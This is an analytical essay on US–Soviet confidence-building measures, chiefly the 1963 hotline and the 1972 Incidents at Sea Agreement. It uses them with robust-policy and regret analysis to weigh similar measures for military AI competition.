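# Cold War confidence-building measures as a test of policy robustness, and what they suggest for AI competition

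## What confidence-building measures are and when a policy counts as robust

Two armed rivals can end up fighting because of an accident or a misread signal, even if neither wants a war. Confidence-building measures are arrangements rivals make to reduce this danger. Examples include a direct line between capitals, advance notice of missile tests, limits on how close warships may come to each other, and agreed flights over the other side's bases. The United States and the Soviet Union began setting up such measures in 1963, and Russia took over the Soviet role in them after 1991.

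Their record has drawn new attention as armed forces adopt artificial intelligence. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed similar measures for military AI. Whether that is a good idea depends partly on how the original measures fared as relations between the two countries improved and worsened, and partly on what it means for a policy to hold up when nobody knows what the future will be like.

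### Misread signals and the security dilemma

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy was tracking B-59, a Soviet diesel submarine carrying one nuclear-armed torpedo. American ships dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface, and that night it came up to charge its batteries. The National Security Archive (2022), which publishes declassified documents, has reconstructed what happened next. The commander, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower and saw searchlights, aircraft 20 to 30 metres overhead and bursts of cannon fire alongside. He thought B-59 was under attack, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment happened to be blocking the stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower. He saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back,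 and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Parts of this story are second-hand. The crewmen and the fellow commander who described the order did not witness the exchange on the tower. In his only public account, from 1997, Arkhipov avoided the question of nuclear use, but he confirmed the low passes and the gunfire, and said the captain was too dazzled to understand what was happening. Washington had issued a notice of its surfacing procedures, but the signals still looked like war to Savitsky. The Americans did not know at the time how close he had come to using the torpedo.

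Rivals are prone to such misreadings partly because of what political scientists call the security dilemma. No authority above states can enforce their promises, so each state arms to protect itself, and its weapons threaten others. Those states arm in response and come to see the first as hostile. Fear can drive this spiral even when both governments would be content to be left alone.

How much of the Cold War the security dilemma explains is disputed. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, compared the idea with the archival evidence and concluded that it explains only part of the conflict. On this reading, the conflict was fundamentally a clash of two social systems, and Soviet leaders wanted more than the status quo. If that is right, no amount of reassurance would have ended the rivalry. But the two governments still had a narrower interest in common. As CNAS puts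 it, both wanted any war between them to result from a deliberate decision rather than an accident or a misunderstanding.

*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) helps to explain why rivals might act on that interest while distrusting each other on nearly everything else. Jervis used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely when a player loses little by being exploited. Many confidence-building measures seem to meet that condition. For example, a government whose rival fails to answer the hotline is roughly where it would have been without one.

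### Definition and four kinds

A confidence-building measure is an arrangement between rivals that reduces misreading and accidents through communication, notice, rules of conduct or observation, without limiting the number of weapons. The last condition separates it from arms control, which CNAS also treats as related but distinct. Some sources use the term more broadly. In *A Review of U.S.-USSR Confidence-Building Measures During the Cold War*, Ge, an officer and researcher in China's People's Liberation Army, counts the big arms treaties as confidence-building measures, including the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Emma Ashford counts the same treaty in the Atlantic Council's *Build Cooperation Cycles, Not Security Spirals* (2021). The list in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Military Confidence-Building Measures* also allows for restrictions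 on the number of weapons in use.

The narrower definition, which excludes arms treaties, is more useful for studying robustness. An arms treaty requires a state to give up weapons it might want back if relations worsen, while a hotline does not. That difference may explain why hotlines outlast arms treaties, and a definition that covered both would obscure it.

The practice is older than its name. Ge traces it to 1913, when European states began to invite foreign observers to their exercises, and the hotline dates from 1963. Belgium and Italy proposed the term "confidence-building measures" in 1973, at talks to prepare the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which brought together both Cold War blocs and the neutral states. The conference adopted the term in its concluding document, the *Helsinki Final Act* of 1975, which describes the danger as "misunderstanding or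 miscalculation of military activities", particularly where states lack clear and timely information about what the other side is doing.

Four kinds of measure recur in the US–Soviet record:

- Communication gives rivals a way to talk, above all once something has gone wrong. The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 was the first US–Soviet agreement of this kind. It requires equipment, staff and a willingness to answer.
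- Advance notification is a message that one side sends before an activity, such as a missile test, that the other side could mistake for an attack. The sender gives up some secrecy about what it is about to do.
- Conduct rules set out how forces behave when they meet, for instance by keeping a safe distance. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is the model. The burden falls on captains and pilots, who lose some freedom to harass.
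- Observation allows one side to see for itself, by sending officers to an exercise or aircraft over the other's territory, as under the Open Skies Treaty of 1992. The host has to let a rival in.

If a conduct rule had existed and the crews had obeyed it, the aircraft would have stayed further from B-59's tower. A notice or a telephone call between capitals would have done less to help a captain who had to decide within minutes. Real agreements often combine several kinds of measure. The 1972 agreement, for example, combines rules for ships with signals and regular consultation. CNAS borrows a slightly different scheme from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins. It puts communication and information-sharing under one heading and adds limits on military readiness and operations, which are closer to arms control.

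### The relationship since 1962

All these measures had to work inside a relationship that changed a great deal.

| Period | Relations between Washington and Moscow | Events that mark it |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Acute crisis | Soviet missiles in Cuba |
| About 1969–1979 | Détente, a deliberate easing of tension | First strategic arms agreements (1972), *Helsinki Final Act* (1975) |
| 1979–1985 | Renewed tension | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
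| 1985–1991 | Thaw, then Soviet collapse | Gorbachev takes power; the Soviet Union dissolves |
| 1991–2014 | Workable, with growing friction | Russia succeeds to Soviet agreements |
| 2014–2022 | Decline | Russia annexes Crimea |
| Since February 2022 | Break | Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine |

The labels simplify the history. Détente owed a lot to calculation. Ge attributes it to fear after the Cuban missile crisis, rough nuclear parity, America's troubles in Vietnam and Soviet worry about US overtures to China. Jervis notes that President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger later claimed it had been a way to gain time until renewed competition was politically acceptable in the United States. Some diplomacy also continued during the tense years. A chronology from the National Defense University, a US military college, lists meetings of the Helsinki states in Madrid from November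 1980 to September 1983, and then a conference on confidence-building in Stockholm from January 1984 to September 1986.

The current record is also mixed. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), in which the Secretary-General's advisers survey measures worldwide, describes declining participation and uneven implementation in several established measures. It also finds that crisis communication channels and launch notification arrangements continue to reduce the risk of miscalculation. Because the deterioration has been selective, a bad relationship alone cannot explain which measures failed.

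### Deep uncertainty and robust policy

The officials who negotiated in 1972 could not have drawn up that table in advance. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of how to choose policies when prediction fails, lists the sudden and peaceful end of the Cold War among the well-known failures.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following: the right model of how the world works, the probabilities to put into it, and the value to place on the outcomes. This is worse than the ordinary risk an insurer faces, who does not know whose house will burn but has good figures for how many will. A diplomat in 1972 had no comparable figure for the chance that the Soviet Union would dissolve within twenty years.

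Traditional decision analysis looks for the optimal policy, the one that does best on a fixed set of assumptions. Under deep uncertainty Lempert and colleagues recommend looking for a robust policy instead, one that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. It need not be the best policy in any of them. To measure this they use regret, a quantity they take from the statistician L. J. Savage. The regret of policy *j* in future *f* is the gap between its score and the score of whichever available policy, *j′*, would have done best in that future:

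$$\text{Regret}(j,f)=\max_{j'}\,\text{Performance}(j',f)-\text{Performance}(j,f)$$

A robust policy has small regret in many futures. Some invented scores, from 0 (disaster) to 10 (excellent), show how a robust policy can differ from the one with the best average score. Suppose a government can sign an ambitious treaty that makes it depend on its rival's restraint, agree to a modest confidence-building measure, or do neither.

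| Policy | Relations thaw | Relations stay tense | Relations break down | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious treaty | 10 | 8 | 0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Modest measure | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.3 | 4 |
| No agreement | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.0 | 8 |

The ambitious treaty has the best average score and scores highest in two of the three futures, but if relations break down, it leaves the government that relied on it exposed. The modest measure doesn't score highest in any future, but it never scores below 5, and its largest regret is the smallest of the three options. If 4 is the lowest score the government can accept, only the modest measure is acceptable in every future.

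The averages treat the three futures as equally likely. If a breakdown has probability *p* and the other two futures split the rest evenly, the treaty averages 9(1 − *p*) and the modest measure 5.5 − 0.5*p*, so the treaty has the higher average until *p* reaches about 41%. A government with good reason to put *p* at 10% should probably sign the treaty. When officials' estimates range from 10% to 60%, they have no agreed average to maximise, and robustness becomes the better guide.

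Whether a policy counts as robust depends on which futures the table includes. Without the breakdown column, the ambitious treaty does best in every future. Lempert and colleagues therefore advise analysts to err towards including doubtful futures, since including a few impossible ones does less harm than omitting one that turns out to matter. But a rule that minimises the largest regret can then give too much weight to a remote catastrophe. To limit this problem, they try to identify and state the conditions in which a favoured policy fails, so that decision-makers can judge how seriously to take them. They also favour adaptive policies, which governments revise as they learn more.

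Robustness also depends partly on a leader's attitude to risk. A leader who sees a single brief chance to overturn the existing order may prefer to gamble. An agreement between rivals must be scored separately for each government because either can withdraw, so a measure that looks robust in Washington will not last if Moscow finds it intolerable.

With AI, the list of futures has to cover more than good and bad relations, because the competitors may be in any of several kinds of race.

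### Staying in force, being obeyed, reducing danger

People who call a confidence-building measure a success may mean any of three things: that it stays in force and in use when relations worsen (durability), that the parties do what it requires (compliance), or that it reduces accidents, misreadings or escalation (effectiveness). Durability is fairly easy to establish from official statements and records of use. Establishing compliance requires a record of violations, which governments often keep secret. Effectiveness is the hardest to establish because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the measure.

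A shallow agreement, which asks for little that the parties would not have done anyway, can have an excellent compliance record but little effect. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, an article on treaty law, gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, the climate agreement that measured cuts in emissions against 1990 levels. Russia's emissions had already fallen steeply with the collapse of the Soviet economy, so Russia received credit for reductions it had made before the commitment began.

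A measure can also fail at its main purpose and still do some good, which an assessment of that purpose alone would miss. India and China have agreements meant to prevent escalation along their disputed Himalayan border, but their troops fought there in 2020. Both sides still generally kept to the agreed norm against using firearms, and CNAS judges that this probably reduced deaths.

Discussions of the Cold War measures often overlook these distinctions. Ashford writes in the Atlantic Council brief that the measures were instrumental in preventing conflict, and points out that the calmest periods were those of détente and confidence-building. The pattern is real, but the causation could run the other way, because governments find it easier to sign agreements when relations are already calm. Comparing calm years with dangerous ones cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

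Following one measure across periods is more informative. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was signed during détente, and relations then soured, thawed and soured again. This history is a rough natural test of robustness because it exposed one policy to several futures that its negotiators had not foreseen. If a measure stayed in use in 1975, 1983 and 2023, it did not depend on goodwill between the governments. The test bears most directly on durability, and it is unclear how much durability shows about robustness.

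The Cold War record is also a small sample, with one rivalry, a handful of measures and about six shifts in the political climate, each growing out of the last. The two governments chose which measures to attempt, so the record leaves out any they thought hopeless. They never fought a full-scale war against each other, either before the measures or while they were in place, so counting wars can't show whether the measures helped. Both had nuclear weapons throughout. Jervis argues that dread of nuclear war made leaders hold back in crises, so some of the restraint that seems to come from an agreement may have come from fear.

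## Rules of conduct for warships: the Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet crews endangered each other in ordinary times as well as in crises like the one in which B-59 nearly fired a nuclear torpedo. Any state's warships and aircraft may operate on or over the high seas, so the two sides met there constantly and used these encounters to spy on, obstruct and frighten each other. In 1972 they agreed on rules for such encounters in the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It has outlasted détente, the Soviet Union and both arms agreements from the same summit, although its central yearly meetings seem to have stopped in 2021.

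### Collisions and a slow answer

The deadliest encounters took place in the air, early in the Cold War. They killed more than a hundred American and Soviet aviators under Presidents Truman and Eisenhower, according to the naval historian David Winkler's *Incidents at Sea* (2017). Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, links some of this violence to American surveillance flights, which sometimes entered Soviet airspace and drew fire. The two governments exchanged diplomatic notes and aired their grievances at the United Nations, with mixed results.

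In the 1960s, American and Soviet forces began to harass each other at sea. The Soviet Union had built an ocean-going navy, and its ships began to appear wherever American ships operated, including off Vietnam. Pilots flew low over the other side's decks. Captains "shouldered" rival ships, steering into their sides to push them off course. Crews aimed guns and missile launchers at each other as if about to fire. Aircraft carriers were good targets for harassment because a carrier usually has to hold a steady course while its planes take off and land, so a ship that cuts across its path can halt the flying. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days while trying to keep Soviet ships away from the carrier *Hornet* in the Sea of Japan.

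Washington proposed talks in the spring of 1968, but Moscow did not accept until November 1970. In his encyclopedia entry *Incidents-at-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, William Smith lists two further serious collisions between Soviet warships and American destroyers, in April 1970 and October 1971, and thinks the need for rules was obvious by then.

The first round of talks opened in Moscow in October 1971. Declassified White House memos show that John Warner, then Under Secretary of the Navy, came home with a provisional text that met all the major American objectives, partly because the Soviet delegation had agreed to postpone discussing encounters between aircraft, a subject of great concern to it. Warner's instructions had not allowed him to discuss that subject, and he expected Moscow to withhold final approval until a second round dealt with it. Helmut Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *NSSM on US-Soviet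 Incidents at Sea Talks*, advised Henry Kissinger that a more formal understanding was probably in the American interest, but he wanted a study first to make sure that the negotiating position would "adequately protect our operational and intelligence interests".

The second round took place in Washington in May 1972. Under the final text, pilots are to take care around the other side's aircraft as well as its ships, so Moscow seems to have got at least part of what it wanted. According to Smith, each round lasted only nine days because naval staffs ran the talks as a practical discussion and kept them away from political attention. Warner, by then Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet Navy, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. Few people outside the two navies paid much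 attention, since the same summit produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the first limits on strategic weapons.

### What the agreement requires

Seafarers already had international rules for avoiding collisions, such as which ship must give way to which. The agreement holds both navies to those rules and adds others for things that merchant crews never do. In the summary by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows arms control, the main duties are these:

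- Ships keep out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring in areas of heavy traffic.
- A ship that is watching another keeps a safe distance, so as to avoid "embarrassing or endangering" it.
- Crews do not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or light up their bridges.
- Ships use accepted international signals when they manoeuvre close to one another, and warn vessels when submarines are exercising nearby.
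- Aircraft commanders use "the greatest caution and prudence" in approaching the other side's ships and aircraft. They may not stage mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

The rule for surveillance ships lets the two navies keep watching each other and regulates only how they do it. Both valued surveillance, so neither was likely to agree to a ban. The agreement does ban simulated attacks, because they could provoke a real one. A captain who sees missile launchers swing towards his ship can't tell a drill from an attack until it is too late to respond, so he may feel pressure to fire first.

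Under the remaining provisions, each side gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints about incidents go through the naval attachés, the officers who represent their navy at an embassy, so the navies can exchange protests without first involving their foreign ministries in a dispute. Delegations from the two navies meet once a year to review how the rules are working, and the two sides take turns hosting.

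Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American side at the first review, in Washington in May 1973, told his delegation to collect no intelligence and to admit to themselves that the Russians could be right. Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) describes how the Soviet delegation's luggage went missing on a connecting flight. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel falsely replied, for reasons he never understood, that the Americans had not finished searching it. For the rest of the visit, Alekseyev told people how honest Weinel was.

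That meeting led to a protocol in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships. The two governments signed it on 22 May 1973, and it took effect the same day. The first review had begun only eight days earlier, so the navies had a quick way to fill a gap that both saw.

The agreement's renewal terms probably make it more durable. It ran for three years at first and renews automatically for further three-year periods. Either government can leave on six months' written notice, but one that is angry or busy with other things stays in unless it decides to withdraw. If the agreement had needed a new signature every three years, it would have come up for one in 1981, not long after the invasion of Afghanistan.

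### What it leaves out

Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, in metres, between ships and aircraft of the two sides. The US Navy refused and insisted on general standards of conduct. Moss, a specialist in US–Soviet relations at the US Naval War College, argued in a 2018 review of the dispute for the U.S. Naval Institute that the agreement was possible only because Moscow gave way, with a promise that the two sides could return to the question. They have never settled it. In 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, who chaired the defence committee of the Russian parliament, was still complaining that the agreement sets no minimum distance.

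A fixed distance is easy to check, since a radar track shows whether a pilot came too close, whereas admirals can disagree about what "prudence" requires. Moss leans towards fixed distances for this reason, and adds that modern sensors allow ships and aircraft to watch each other from further away than in 1972. But a fixed distance would have limited American surveillance, which Sonnenfeldt wanted to protect, and it might have encouraged some pilots to fly right up to the limit.

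The agreement also leaves out encounters between submerged submarines, an omission that the United States insisted on, according to Smith. It calls for a warning when submarines exercise near other vessels but has no rules for one submarine trailing another. Such rules would have been hard to write without discussing where the submarines were and how the other side found them. The agreement does not apply in territorial waters, and it does not mention uncrewed craft, which nobody had much reason to include in 1972. It also provides no court or referee, so if the two navies disagree about what happened, they can only argue with each other.

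### The USS *Harlan County*, April 1980

In the spring of 1980 the US Navy sent the *Harlan County*, a tank landing ship, to the Barents Sea to watch Soviet forces practise hunting submarines. The Soviet Navy kept its missile submarines close to home to protect them, so it had reason to resent the ship's presence. Winkler's essay *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) describes how the Pentagon handled the case. The United States counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft between 11 and 18 April, and navy officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April.

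The yearly review was due next, in Moscow on 12 May. But Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan in December, and the Pentagon's international security office had already considered postponing the meeting or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, was now considering a delay too. On 29 April Vice Admiral S. R. Foley asked the Pentagon to approve a ninety-day postponement if Hayward wanted one.

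M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against delaying the review. Moscow could claim that a delay breached the agreement and that the two sides would have to renegotiate it. The review was also the place to seek redress for violations, and the navy had eight to raise. The Pentagon did not approve the delay, and two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow to discuss the *Harlan County*.

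Cifrino's second argument goes against how governments often treat a meeting, as a favour to withdraw when the other side misbehaves. This meeting was meant to discuss the misbehaviour, so cancelling it would mainly have hurt the side with the complaint. The same reasoning would apply in almost any bad year in relations, as long as the navies kept encountering each other at sea.

The Americans showed their displeasure over Afghanistan in other ways. They declined the lavish entertainment outside Moscow that had been part of earlier visits. Their hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The visits remained spartan under President Reagan. Soviet delegates had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in Virginia. In 1982 the Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, forbade the American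 delegation to travel overnight outside Moscow. According to Winkler, the talks themselves stayed cordial from 1981 to 1983.

At a news conference three weeks after the 1983 review, John Lehman, Reagan's Secretary of the Navy, said that when some form of Soviet harassment began to look like a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next yearly meeting "and those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed its own procedures after Soviet officers objected to the way American fighters closed in on Soviet bombers that flew out against US exercises. Lehman was not an obvious supporter of easy relations with Moscow, which makes his praise more credible, though he was also describing the performance of his own service.

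### Tests from 1973 to 1988

In October 1973, when the rules were less than a year and a half old, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and the American and Soviet fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposite sides. *Cold War at sea* calls this the agreement's first major test and concludes that it passed. That is Winkler's judgement of how the crews behaved, and it does not rule out some rough encounters. Still, the two fleets got through the war without fighting each other, though neither side had much practice with the rules.

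Ten years later the agreement came under greater pressure, because the Soviet Navy itself was involved. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a passenger jet, west of Sakhalin Island. American and Japanese ships searched the sea for wreckage, and Soviet ships tried to get in their way. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, who took part in the reviews, called this "a very severe challenge to the agreement". The Americans protested through the agreed channel. Foley, by then commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled the message as telling the Soviets to "cut it out" if the agreement meant anything, and said that they did. At the 1984 review Kurth found the Soviet delegates conciliatory and open about what had happened.

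Soviet crews had been harassing the searchers and stopped after a complaint, which is some of the best evidence that the agreement changed behaviour. The account comes from the later recollections of American officers, who could not see Moscow's orders to its ships. The Soviet government may have wanted to calm things down for other reasons.

In March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead Major Arthur Nicholson, an American liaison officer. The killing angered the Pentagon just as the two navies were due to meet again that year, but Lehman did not let it affect his view of the agreement. As Afghanistan, Flight 007 and other events soured relations, the navy-to-navy contact had become the only direct contact between the two militaries, according to Winkler's dissertation, and officers also used it to raise other concerns.

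On 12 February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately collided with two American warships in the Black Sea. The cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* had entered Soviet territorial waters to assert the right of innocent passage, which allows a warship to cross another state's coastal waters if it does nothing threatening on the way. The same two ships had done this in March 1986 and left after about two hours. This time the Soviet frigate *Bezzavetny* bumped the *Yorktown* to push it out, and a smaller Soviet ship bumped the *Caron*. The collision caused minor damage to the *Yorktown*'s hull.

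The United States and the Soviet Union each knew what the other was doing, but they disagreed about whether it was legal. The agreement covers the high seas, and in any case it has no means of deciding whose ships may be in a given stretch of water. The two governments dealt with the dispute separately, in a 1989 joint statement on how to interpret the right of innocent passage. In Winkler's view, that statement ended the Cold War at sea.

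### Close passes and silence since 2021

The Russian Navy took over the agreement and kept attending the reviews. In 2012 the two delegations celebrated its fortieth anniversary at the Naval Observatory in Washington. Two years later Russia annexed Crimea, and Congress barred cooperation between the two militaries. Meetings under the agreement still continued, though with what Moss calls "breaks of several years".

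The encounters got worse at the same time. On 12 April 2016 two Russian Su-24 attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. The Russian state agency TASS said the ship was about 70 kilometres from a Russian naval base. In February 2017 an Su-24 came within 200 yards of the destroyer *Porter* in the Black Sea, flying at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. That November a Russian fighter flew within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft, or within five feet according to some reports.

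US rules of engagement oblige a captain to defend the ship against a hostile act or a show of hostile intent. Moss asks at what point a fast pass at deck level becomes such a show. A captain has a few seconds to decide, and the agreement gives no number to help. Winkler, writing in 2016, called that spring's incidents rare hiccups in a 44-year record, an assessment that seemed somewhat too favorable by the end of 2017.

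The two navies did at least discuss these encounters. They met in Moscow in June 2016, eight weeks after the passes over the *Donald Cook*, and in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017. U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017) describes the Newport meeting as a professional discussion. Further reviews followed in Moscow in July 2018 and in Washington in July 2019. The pandemic prevented a review in 2020. The next took place in Moscow on 25 May 2021, the 49th anniversary of the signing, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

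That seems to have been the last review, as neither navy appears to have announced one since. By the agreement's fiftieth anniversary in May 2022, Russia was fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine. The agreement was still in place in December 2023, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, and there is no sign that either government has given notice to leave. If neither has, it renewed automatically in May 2023 and again in May 2026, during the worst period in relations since the early 1980s. Each side can still send complaints through its attachés. But the five-year gap in reviews is the longest known interruption since 2014, and officers no longer meet to turn those complaints into changed procedures.

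The United States and Russia have resumed military contact at a higher level. In February 2026 they agreed in Abu Dhabi to restore a channel suspended since the autumn of 2021, before the invasion of Ukraine. gCaptain's *Military meeting with Russia and Ukraine* (2026) describes it as a direct line between General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands US forces in Europe, and General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff. The generals can use it to calm a crisis, but they are unlikely to discuss at length how fighters should approach a patrol aircraft.

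Moscow still sees some use in the model. Twelve NATO members have signed incidents-at-sea agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. Britain signed in 1986 and West Germany in 1988. The most recent agreement, with Turkey, dates from 2004 and took effect in 2008. In October 2026 Russia offered one to Denmark, according to Kommersant's *Россия призвала Данию к соглашению о предотвращении военных инцидентов в Балтике* (2026). Denmark declined, according to RT's *Дания отказалась от соглашения с Россией о предотвращении ЧП в море* (2026). Such an offer is easy for Moscow to make and makes it look reasonable, so it is weak evidence of how Russian pilots would behave. The refusal suggests that a government may find it harder to sign such an agreement when relations are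 bad than to stay in one it already has.

### Did the number of incidents fall?

People who dealt with the agreement in its first decade were sure that it had reduced incidents. In 1985 Lehman said their frequency was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". Winkler also finds that the number dropped substantially in the first ten years.

Long-run totals are less helpful than they look. Charles Bogart, in a review of *Incidents at Sea*, reports that Winkler's book lists some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972, and more than 300 reportable incidents from 1972 to 2016. That works out at about nine a year before the agreement and seven a year after it, which would be a disappointing result for a celebrated measure. But the two lists count different things:

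| | 1945–1972 | 1972–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases listed | About 250 | More than 300 |
| Average per year | About 9 | About 7 |
| Other side | Soviet forces and Soviet clients | Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies |
| Kind of case | Adversarial encounters, including attacks on aircraft | Reportable incidents |

The earlier average spreads the bad years of the late 1960s over nearly three decades, and the later one includes China, which never joined the agreement. The agreement also gave captains more reason to report incidents, because they knew a complaint would reach the other navy and come up at the next review. A low pass that nobody recorded in 1965 could become a reportable incident in 1975, so the agreement may have increased the number of recorded incidents even as it reduced the number that occurred.

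A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per encounter, because ships that meet less often have fewer chances to collide. Winkler's dissertation describes several benign years after the signing, followed by a change in American strategy that brought the two navies into closer contact. Some of the early decline may therefore reflect less contact and the end of the American war in Vietnam. But behaviour remained correct and professional "with small exceptions" even after contact increased in the 1980s, when relations were bad. If détente alone had caused the decline, the earlier behaviour should have returned when relations worsened. It mostly did not, which is better evidence for the agreement than either incident total.

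### Why the navies kept to it, and what critics say

Winkler gives most of the credit to the direct channel between the navies, which did more to change behaviour than ordinary diplomacy had. He argues that officers on both sides shared a bond as seamen that let them put ideology aside and speak frankly. A captain whose ship had nearly been rammed could easily see the need for a rule against ramming. Each navy also risked retaliation in kind, since their ships were within reach of each other every day.

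The Soviet Navy also had status to gain from the agreement. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought that his own side saw the agreement as technical, while Soviet officers valued it because dealing directly with the United States Navy set their service apart. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, an article that opposes a similar deal with Beijing, argues more sharply that the agreement gave the Soviet Navy a relationship the Red Army lacked and raised its standing at home and abroad. This may help to explain why Soviet delegates worked so hard to repair the damage in 1984. It is also a reason to be cautious about copying the agreement, because another rival's armed forces may not care about that kind of recognition, or may want it more than they want the rules.

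Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is more skeptical of the agreement in *Beyond Competition*, a talk for the Wilson Center. Zhang argues from American records of the negotiation that both governments cared less about escaping a common danger than about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other strategic and tactical aims. In Zhang's view, the agreement changed the form of their confrontation without easing the tension between them.

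Much of this is right. The White House memos of 1971 support the claim about motives, and the two navies kept shadowing each other for the rest of the Cold War. The usual reply is that the agreement was meant only to change the form of confrontations, since its purpose, like that of other confidence-building measures, was to make an unintended war less likely. By that standard, a confrontation in which crews keep their distance and point their guns away is an improvement, even if the two governments remain as hostile as before. The self-interest that Zhang describes may also have helped the agreement last, since neither side had given up anything it wanted back when relations soured.

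Zhang's criticism would be stronger if safer encounters had led the navies to seek out more of them. In the 1980s the United States sent its ships closer to Soviet forces and challenged Soviet claims to coastal waters more aggressively. Admirals who trusted the other side to follow the rules may have been more willing to take these risks. There is no direct evidence that they reasoned this way, and Reagan's naval strategy had many other causes.

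The rules work best against risks that neither navy intends, and less well when one side wants the other to feel in danger. A pilot who flies past a destroyer at deck level, on orders or with superiors' approval, is using the danger to send a message, and a yearly meeting can do little about that unless someone above the pilot wants the passes to stop. A 2016 report published by Russia Matters concluded that the existing mechanisms were inadequate in modern conditions. It called for zero tolerance, especially from the Russian leadership, of reckless behaviour by individual commanders, and asked governments to make sure that their forces knew and applied the rules.

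## Hotlines and advance notice of missile launches

Rules of conduct help crews who can see each other, but a radar officer tracking a missile launched thousands of kilometres away can't see why it was launched. Only the government that ordered the launch knows, so Washington and Moscow have built direct lines to explain their actions to each other. They use them for emergency messages between leaders and for routine notices that duty officers send before missile launches. Leaders have seldom needed the emergency line. The notices have continued through the war in Ukraine and the end of the last treaty that limited the two arsenals.

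### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in full. By the last day Khrushchev was broadcasting his reply on Moscow radio to save time. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva that set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August.

The link carried only text, typed on teleprinters, rather than calls on the red telephone usually shown in films. Text suited the purpose better because a leader on the telephone has to answer at once, through an interpreter, and may say something rash or mishear a threat. Each side could write in its own language, and the other could translate the message carefully and discuss it before replying. The operators used a simple cipher, encrypting each message with a strip of random key that they never used again, so neither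 government had to show the other how its own secret codes worked.

The American terminal was in the Pentagon. Operators on both sides sent test messages every hour, often passages of literature, which kept the equipment and the staff ready. The weak point was the cable, which ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. It failed several times, once because a Finnish farmer ploughed through it. A backup radio circuit ran through Tangier.

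In September 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits, which came into service in 1978. In July 1984 they agreed to add fax to send maps and charts. That was less than a year after the Soviet Union shot down Flight 007, and relations were about as bad as at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. Since 2008 the link has run over a computer network. Neither side seems to have ever seriously threatened to disconnect it, probably because it would gain very little by doing so.

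### Messages in two wars

The hotline's first real test came on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first message that morning. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, later recalled that he had to have the line extended from the Pentagon to the White House, which had no terminal. Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about twenty messages in six days.

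A message sent during the Six-Day War of 1967 is probably the clearest example of a hotline working as intended. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, apparently in error. The United States sent aircraft from the carrier *Saratoga* towards the scene, which was close to Egypt, a Soviet partner. Soviet crews nearby could have mistaken the flight for an American intervention in the war. President Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and asked him to inform the others concerned. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. Nobody can know what Moscow would have concluded without the message, but it directly addressed a specific danger.

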